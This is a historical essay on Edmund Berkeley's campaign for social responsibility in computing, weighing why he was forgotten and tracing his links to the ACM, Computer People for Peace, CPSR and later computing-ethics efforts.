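Longo's draft quotes the statement in the IEEE Computer Society's biography of Berkeley that the ACM never publicly referred to his 1972 speech. That may have been true until the ACM's magazine printed Jim Adams's obituary of Berkeley sixteen years later. Longo credits the obituary's passage about the speech to Walter Carlson, who sounds more amused than embarrassed in recalling that Berkeley "picked up an armload of verbal baseball bats and laid about with great vigor".

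The ACM kept honouring Berkeley after his death, so it probably wasn't trying to erase him. In *president's letter*, a page in the ACM's magazine, Kocher and Bruemmer (1989) presented him as the ACM's principal founder and discussed preserving his papers, which include files on the ethical use of computers. In 2015 the ACM published Longo's biography of him as the sixth volume of its book series.

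Berkeley's campaign for social responsibility in computing has faded from memory. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on March 20th* marks his birthday by mentioning the Mark II, the ACM and *Giant Brains*, but leaves out the campaign. The IEEE Computer Society's biography is fuller, and reports that many people accepted him as "the conscience of the computer industry". But Roach (2024), in *Edmund Berkeley (1909-1988)*, still introduced him as "a name unfamiliar to many today". This neglect need not mean that anyone deliberately wrote him out of the history.

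### What the investigations cost him

The evidence that Berkeley came under political suspicion is good but limited. Longo's biography has a chapter on national security investigations from 1948 to 1955, with sections on the Rosenberg spy case, constitutional rights and "Defense Against Unnamed Sources". The last heading suggests that Berkeley had to answer accusations from people he could not identify. Investigators might have been interested in his 1934 visit to the Soviet Union, part of a tour of ten European countries paid for with an inheritance.

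He met the same suspicion inside the peace movement. By 1959 he was on the national board of the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), a disarmament group. The archivists' guide to his papers, reproduced in SNAC's *Berkeley, Edmund Callis*, describes letters between Berkeley, the SANE leader Norman Cousins and the chemist Linus Pauling about a 1960 controversy over possible communists in the organisation.

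The harm that the suspicion did him is harder to show. Longo writes in the draft that he "paid a high price for his principled stand", but names no job, contract or clearance that he lost. His largest known sacrifice was his post at Prudential, which he gave up in July 1948, and the known reasons were internal to the company. Besides the ban on his peace work and the change of vice-presidents, Akera mentions delays in the computer study, which had damaged Berkeley's credibility. During the years of the investigations, Berkeley served as the ACM's secretary until 1953, started his magazine, and incorporated his business in 1954.

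Berkeley also avoided some opportunities by choice. In a 1952 article for *Astounding Science Fiction*, he described himself as one of those who "do not wish to be contaminated with classified information". He wrote this during the investigations, so he may have been presenting an exclusion as a preference.

Later he did accept some military work. According to the archivists' guide, he consulted part time for a firm called Information International, particularly on a Navy project about computer-assisted explanation and LISP. John McCarthy designed the LISP programming language in the late 1950s, so this work must have come after the investigations, which evidently had not shut Berkeley out for good. The job also complicates his 1972 demand that people quit military work, although explanation software is far removed from weapons.

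The comparison with Engelbart gives Longo's argument only limited support. Engelbart was born in 1925, sixteen years after Berkeley, and both men spent most of their working lives in the Cold War. They differed more clearly in how their work was funded. Engelbart ran a laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute with money from the Defense Department, among others, while Berkeley lived mainly on income from his own business. Longo's argument might still hold if the Cold War favored people who took military funds and left others little chance of building a large system. But Engelbart also left behind the mouse, which most computer users have held, while Berkeley left teaching kits. Historians of technology would probably have been more interested in the mouse even if the FBI had never opened a file on Berkeley.

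### Less political explanations

Berkeley's business was small and scattered across publishing, kits, consulting, correspondence courses and talks. His magazine's second editor, Neil Macdonald, was Berkeley himself under a pen name. The IEEE Computer Society's *Neil D. Macdonald*, a mock obituary in which Macdonald dies "at the same instant" as Berkeley, reports that this was discovered only when Eric Weiss asked for material for Berkeley's real obituary. Working this way, Berkeley left no laboratory or university department to keep his name in use. His office manager, Patrick McGovern, went on to found a large company, International Data Corporation.

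His manner also made enemies, including some who had no political quarrel with him. In 1947 Samuel Williams, who had led the engineering of Bell Laboratories' relay computers, told a colleague that he was "not in sympathy at all with Ed Berkeley's new organization". Akera reports that Williams disliked seeing someone so junior take the initiative and thought an existing committee on mathematical tables could do the job, though Williams still hoped to be included if anything came of it. In a private note of December 1946 about whether to go into business for himself, Berkeley listed "moody salesmanship" among his own weaknesses.

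The later contents of Computers and Automation probably hurt his reputation as well. In May 1970 the magazine carried a long article by Richard Sprague on using computers to study photographs of the Kennedy assassination. The following year it advertised Berkeley's notebook on common sense, whose subject was "what is generally true and important". Readers who had subscribed for news of computers could reasonably have concluded that the editor had lost interest in the subject. This might explain why few people later looked in his magazine for the beginnings of computing ethics. It can't explain why the ACM did so little with the 1958 report, and the ACM still chose to honour him in 1972.

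None of these explanations rules out Longo's. Suspicion may have made a difficult, independent man more isolated than he would have been anyway. But the evidence for the investigations is much stronger than the evidence that they caused his obscurity.

### The word "brain"

A different criticism concerns Berkeley's best-known book, *Giant Brains*. According to the IEEE Computer Society's biography, the book "fastened the 'brain' name on computers" and was somewhat optimistic about what they would soon do, and Berkeley "never recanted".

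The habit of describing computers in biological terms predates Berkeley. *Conjoined Twins*, a column on the history of artificial intelligence in Communications of the ACM, traces it to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1945 called the logic elements of his planned computer neurons, its components organs and its storage memory. Von Neumann was drawing on Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had argued that real neurons work as on-off switches. Berkeley went further, reasoning that if Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false, describes both neurons and telephone switches, then a computer running a program is doing the same kind of thing as a person thinking, only with less complexity.

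Berkeley counted a machine as a mechanical brain if it handled information, moved it from one part of itself to another, and had flexible control over the order of its operations. It did not have to write a sonnet or win at chess. Simon, the little machine whose design he published in the book, met this definition with two light bulbs, some relays and two paper-tape readers.

Von Neumann avoided calling computers brains. In the lectures he was preparing when he became fatally ill in 1955, he argued that neurons mix analogue and digital mechanisms, so they are not equivalent to switches. If he was right, the first premise of Berkeley's argument is false. In 1950, Turing had proposed a far more demanding test, that a machine pass for a human in written conversation, and thought educated people would take another fifty years to accept talk of thinking machines. The researchers who founded artificial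 intelligence in the mid-1950s also reserved the word "thinking" for difficult activities such as learning and using language. *Conjoined Twins* calls this a retreat from the idea that every computer was already thinking, and concludes that Berkeley's framing "did not stick".

That seems to contradict the IEEE Computer Society's biography and Longo, who believes that the brain metaphor did much to shape how people understand computers. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because people can keep using a nickname in ordinary speech after specialists have rejected the theory behind it.

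Berkeley warned in 1949 about "machines that think", but by his definition every computer was one, including the guidance system of a missile. Modern readers who take the phrase to mean machines with human-level intelligence will therefore overestimate his foresight.

Berkeley's book reached at least one founder of artificial intelligence. Herbert Simon, who designed a program that proved theorems in logic with Allen Newell, first learned about computers from the book and then built a mail-order logic kit sold as a "genuine brain machine". This evidence suggests that Berkeley interested him in building thinking machines, but there is no sign that the warnings in the last chapter influenced him.

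### His place in histories of ethics and AI

Histories of computer ethics usually name Wiener as the founder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Ethics* moves from Wiener to Donn Parker of SRI International, who in the mid-1960s began collecting examples of computer professionals behaving illegally or unethically. It seemed to him that people "left their ethics at the door" when they entered a computer centre.

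Berkeley belongs between Wiener and Parker by date, since he and his committee wrote their report for the ACM in 1958, but there are reasons why the usual order omits him. Wiener offered a general theory of communication and control that philosophers could later build on. Parker went on to lead the drafting of the ACM's first code of professional conduct, which gave members rules to follow. Berkeley's committee produced findings that did not commit the ACM to anything. Leaving him out therefore would not much distort a history of ideas or of professional rules, but a history of people who tried to make the profession discuss its own work needs to include him.

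*Conjoined Twins*, a history of artificial intelligence, instead presents him as an enthusiast who expected computers to match the human brain quickly and eventually surpass it. He also forecast machine translation, speech recognition and automated psychological therapy. He does not appear in Muehlhauser's timeline of early ideas about AI catastrophe. Berkeley shared Turing's belief that machines could surpass the human brain, but unlike Turing he was not alarmed by it.

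Some recent work gives more weight to his warnings. The historian W. Patrick McCray begins *ReadMe* (2025), his history of computing told through books, with *Giant Brains*. According to the Computer History Museum's *Read Me* (2026), an account of a talk by McCray, Berkeley used *Giant Brains* to warn that computers could be dangerous "if not developed with robust ethics and morals". This description is fair to the book's last chapter, but it makes Berkeley sound more like a present-day ethicist than he was, because in 1949 he trusted inspectors and regulators at least as much as the morals of developers.

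McCray turns next to Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. People's emotional reactions to it horrified him, and he criticised his own profession in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Roach has found that he and Berkeley were in touch. Berkeley's papers include documents from 1965, apparently sent by Weizenbaum, that show how strongly a user could respond to ELIZA. Berkeley therefore knew of an early case of the automated therapy he had forecast, but the documents don't show that he influenced Weizenbaum's later criticism, since the material went from Weizenbaum to him.

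## His links to Computer People for Peace and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Computer People for Peace and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, two later groups of American computer workers, held views close to Berkeley's. This similarity doesn't show that he influenced them, because the Vietnam War and the nuclear arms race led many people who had never heard of him to similar views. Showing influence requires more specific evidence, such as a member who had worked with him or a document that cites him.

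### Computer People for Peace

Computer workers in New York who opposed the Vietnam War founded Computer People for Peace in 1968 or 1969. The group had about 200 members, according to The Outline's *Remembering the ’70s activist group that tried to save us*. It was originally called Computer Professionals for Peace. *Computer People for Peace*, a web page with scans of the group's newsletter, reports that members dropped "Professionals" in October 1970, partly because the word "smacked of elitism".

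Computer People for Peace called its newsletter *Interrupt*, after the signal that makes a computer break off what it is doing. Joan Greenbaum, who had learned programming at IBM, was one of its editors. She told Kagan (2019), in *Mainframe, Interrupted*, that members secretly copied leaflets on Xerox machines at work and took antiwar literature to ACM conventions, where people were "dumbfounded", though some asked to join the mailing list. In 1969 the group petitioned the ACM to oppose the war, discrimination in the computer field, and mass data banks that threatened privacy. According to Collective Action in Tech, an online record of protests by technology workers, members collected 320 signatures in New York against the military's use of technology.

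Berkeley's magazine, Computers and Automation, printed the same demands in April 1969 under the name of a different group, the ACM's Special Interest Committee on Social Implications of Computing. The ACM's president, Bernard Galler, had dissolved the committee for "lack of interest". Its secretary, Robert Shapiro, protested in a letter that nobody had told him, and enclosed an essay and a resolution that a committee meeting in New York had passed on 20 February. The resolution's wording matches the petition that Kagan quotes, so the two groups probably shared members, or at least a draft. Berkeley also published the essay, which Shapiro had wanted the ACM to publish in its own journal.

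Writing as the ACM's first secretary, Berkeley called the dissolution "null and void" and urged readers to sign a separate petition to restore the committee. The petition's sponsors included Patrick McGovern, his former office manager, and Donn Parker, who collected accounts of computer professionals' misdeeds. More than 100 people met in Boston on 14 May to discuss it, and Berkeley reported that they included "many members of Computer Professionals for Peace". Three days later the ACM's Council voted about 17 to 4 to order a plan for a new committee.

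Berkeley was therefore a useful ally in the spring of 1969. His printing of the demands can't have inspired them, because the resolution dates from February and *Interrupt* had reached its fifth issue by March. Members may have read his earlier articles, but neither Greenbaum's interview nor The Outline's history mentions him.

The essay that Shapiro enclosed does resemble the locksmith article. It argued that if Germany had computerised its war effort in the 1930s, German computer professionals would have had a duty not to cooperate with the Nazis, and that the American case was "little different". Berkeley had used the Nuremberg trial for much the same purpose eleven years earlier. But opponents of the war often made comparisons with Nazi Germany, and the essay does not refer to him. It also asked more of the ACM than Berkeley's 1958 committee had. That committee had agreed not to recommend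 an official position, whereas the essay argued that "professional neutrality" supported whoever was already in power, and called for the ACM to lobby the government.

William Harrison, a reader from New Jersey, wrote that Shapiro and Berkeley both overrated their profession, and that a programmer at the State Department was no better qualified to comment on foreign policy than an electrician who worked there. Berkeley conceded that knowing about computers does not make anyone an expert in another field, but denied that it obliges anyone to keep silent. This was a more modest answer than he had given to the same objection in 1958.

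Computer People for Peace also had a plan for the problem facing Berkeley's locksmith, that somebody else will take the job. Its members hoped to unite programmers and machine operators in one union, because together they could "shut down everything". Greenbaum took time off work to organise it. She found the operators interested, including many Black workers who had not been to college, but the programmers were well paid and thought of themselves as professionals. She remembered making progress only at New York University and one city agency. In her experience, the sense of being professionals that Berkeley had appealed to made it hard to get computer people to act together.

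Greenbaum later wrote that the group had started with military work and moved on to related issues. It raised bail for Clark Squire, a programmer and Black Panther, but the judge refused to release him. A 1971 advertisement reproduced by Animal New York said that computers were "increasingly being used as a means of oppression". The next year, members told Congress that they could not design data banks that would give the public the protection it needed. The group had disbanded by 1974.

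### A mailing list at Xerox

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in 1981 as a mailing list at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center for people worried about nuclear war. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) is the fullest account of its early years and draws on archives and interviews with seven of its leading figures. One founder, Severo Ornstein, had worked on SAGE, a computerised air defence system. Members named the organisation in the summer of 1982 and registered it as a non-profit early the next year.

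One of CPSR's main models was Physicians for Social Responsibility, a group of doctors who opposed nuclear war. CPSR copied its local chapters and its way of taking a moral position while speaking as experts. Finn and DuPont also describe Computer People for Peace as an early influence on some members. Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who later became CPSR's president, had belonged to both.

Finn and DuPont never mention Berkeley. They focus on 1981 to 1992, so a founder of CPSR could still have read him. But they name several other groups from the 1960s and 1970s, so he was probably not a model for CPSR. The only visible link between Berkeley and CPSR is Winograd, who had belonged to a group whose demands Berkeley once printed. This link is weak and doesn't show that Winograd took any ideas from Berkeley.

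### "Wrong" or "won't work"

Berkeley argued in 1958 that people who build a weapon's guidance share the guilt for its use, whereas CPSR's best-known argument was that the weapon would fail. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman often led discussions among members about whether to oppose military computing as wrong or only as technically unworkable. Brian Cantwell Smith, CPSR's first president, strongly favoured technical arguments.

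CPSR's main target was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which President Reagan announced in March 1983. SDI was meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, and computers would have to direct it. CPSR argued that the software would be too large and complex to trust. Nobody could test it under real conditions, and an enemy might attack in a way its programmers had not foreseen.

Readers of Berkeley's magazine had seen this argument fourteen years earlier. In July 1969 it printed a letter opposing an earlier antimissile system, written by Daniel McCracken, a writer on programming. He asked readers to imagine an airline reservation system that its makers had tested for five years on invented data. It then had to serve its first 20 real customers in seven seconds, with no warning and no failures. He invited computer people to sign a joint statement. By 1970 the group Computer Professionals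 Against ABMs was issuing newsletters, and the artificial intelligence researcher Edward Feigenbaum kept one of its papers, *Organization of Computer Experts Calls ABM Project a Dangerous Mistake* (1971).

Berkeley had attacked the same antimissile system in an April editorial, mostly as a source of profit for military contractors. His one technical objection, which he credited to Senator Edward Kennedy, was that the first nuclear explosion in the upper atmosphere would make it impossible to locate the second incoming missile by radio. His magazine carried both kinds of argument long before CPSR existed, but there is no sign that CPSR's founders got theirs from it.

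The technical argument could persuade people who did not fully accept the moral one. David Parnas, a computer scientist on SDI's advisory panel, did not share all of CPSR's objections to computers in nuclear weapons research. He resigned in June 1985 because he believed the programme's goals "cannot be attained". In his resignation letter, he described colleagues dazzled by the money and speakers delighted by the endless technical challenges. Berkeley's stranger had offered the locksmith the same temptations, and Parnas did what Berkeley thought the locksmith should have done, though for a technical reason.

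An argument about reliability also avoids Harrison's objection, since computer people are qualified to judge software, but it stops applying once the machine works. Berkeley thought the antipersonnel bombs he condemned in 1972 were wrong because of what they were designed to do, and proof that they were reliable would have strengthened his case. Doubts about reliability can also become a reason to spend more on research.

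Berkeley's argument covers weapons that work, but it persuades only people who already distrust the customer. People who saw their missiles as a deterrent did not distrust the customer.

CPSR sometimes combined technical and moral arguments. In 1984, Ornstein, Smith and Suchman wrote an article about the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Defense Department programme to develop artificial intelligence with military uses. According to Finn and DuPont, the three warned that such systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". From this technical premise they drew the moral conclusion that nobody should let the systems make decisions that could have devastating consequences. The danger they described was loss of control, so in this respect they were closer to Wiener's 1960 essay than to the locksmith parable. The closest parallel in Berkeley's work is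 the accidental war he imagined in the same article as the parable.

It is hard to tell how much CPSR affected SDI, which ran for eight years and cost $22 billion. CPSR's 1988 report on the FBI's national crime database was a clearer success, and Berkeley's campaign has no comparable one. Eric Roberts, CPSR's president, wrote that the report received public credit when the FBI dropped a plan to track the movements of people, including some it had not charged with any crime.

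### The turn to civil liberties

Work of this kind gradually replaced the campaign against nuclear weapons. CPSR had 3,100 members in 1988–89, but membership fell quickly as the Cold War ended, and the organisation was running out of money. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group defending civil liberties online, gave it $275,000 for work on that subject. The gift probably saved CPSR from collapse.

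Some of the founders thought the new direction was a mistake. Winograd complained in 1991 that lawyers were producing most of the civil liberties work and that their arguments were "legal and social ones, not technical ones". He felt that his own professional knowledge had little to do with it, and Ornstein agreed. Berkeley's critics had made a similar objection in 1958 and 1969, but Winograd and Ornstein shared many of his aims. They differed from him in thinking that CPSR had the right to speak as an organisation only on subjects within its members' expertise, whereas Berkeley thought that computer people were responsible for whatever effects their machines had.

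CPSR's civil liberties work helped to launch the Electronic Privacy Information Center in 1994, which still campaigns on privacy though CPSR closed in 2013. Schuler (2013) announced the closure and the organisation's last prize in *CPSR dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*.

### The Wiener award

CPSR had named that prize, the Norbert Wiener Award for Social and Professional Responsibility, after the man usually credited with founding computer ethics. Parnas was the first winner, in 1987, according to *Norbert Wiener Award*, a page by IEEE SSIT, the engineering society that took over the prize. Berkeley was still alive then, but he is not among the winners. Doug Engelbart, whom Longo contrasts with Berkeley, won in 2005.

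CPSR named its award after Norbert Wiener, which suggests that its members saw him as a forerunner, though it may show only that he was famous. Two of the winners had dealt with Berkeley, but CPSR honoured them for their own work. Joseph Weizenbaum, who won in 1988, had apparently sent Berkeley documents about ELIZA, and McCracken, who won in 1989, had used Berkeley's magazine to look for allies.

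### The ACM's codes of ethics

In the code of ethics it adopted in 2018, the ACM tells members to "ensure that the public good is the central concern" in all their professional work. Berkeley's committee did not rank service to humanity above pure knowledge in its report, so the modern code is closer to Berkeley's own opinion than the report he signed was.

There is no known evidence that the people who drafted the ACM's codes used the 1958 report. They had plenty of other models, because engineering societies already had codes that put public welfare first. Parker, who led the drafting of the first ACM code, had co-sponsored the petition that Berkeley printed in 1969, but this shows only that the two men once supported the same cause.

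*Computing's Social Obligation*, Trim's 2019 column in an ACM newsletter, quotes the 2018 code without mentioning Berkeley or his committee. She also describes a 2018 conference where a researcher presented software for labelling crimes as gang-related. When audience members asked about its ethical implications, he replied, "I'm just an engineer." Saul Gorn had defended a similar division of labour sixty years earlier, while serving on Berkeley's committee.

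### The locksmith today

Berkeley's influence is easiest to document in the last few years, because people who retell his story name him. Longo used his story in 2013 to raise questions about military drones and government data collection. *Computing history & social activism* (Engebretson, 2016) reports that in 2016 the curator of the Charles Babbage Institute, which holds Berkeley's papers, discussed him and an issue of *Interrupt* in the same short programme. This pairing makes them look like parts of one tradition, but Engebretson's summary includes no claim that Berkeley influenced the group.

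LeadDev's 2020 version of the locksmith parable relies on Longo's work for its account of Berkeley's life. In it, the stranger says he will take away the locksmith's phone, and the locksmith lies awake thinking about his shabby apartment and his daughter's hope of going to college. LeadDev also makes the 1972 speech more dramatic by having Berkeley call out audience members by name, whereas Longo reports only that he named Honeywell.

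LeadDev uses the parable to ask whether open-source software encourages developers to avoid responsibility. The comparison is awkward because Berkeley's main rule was that the locksmith must examine his customer. Developers who release open-source code let anyone use it, often without learning who does, so they have no customer to examine. Applying the parable to them would require explaining what they should do instead, such as refusing to publish certain programs or restricting their use.

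In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They acted together as people who build the technology, much as Berkeley had wanted computer scientists to do, but his campaign is not known to have led to theirs.
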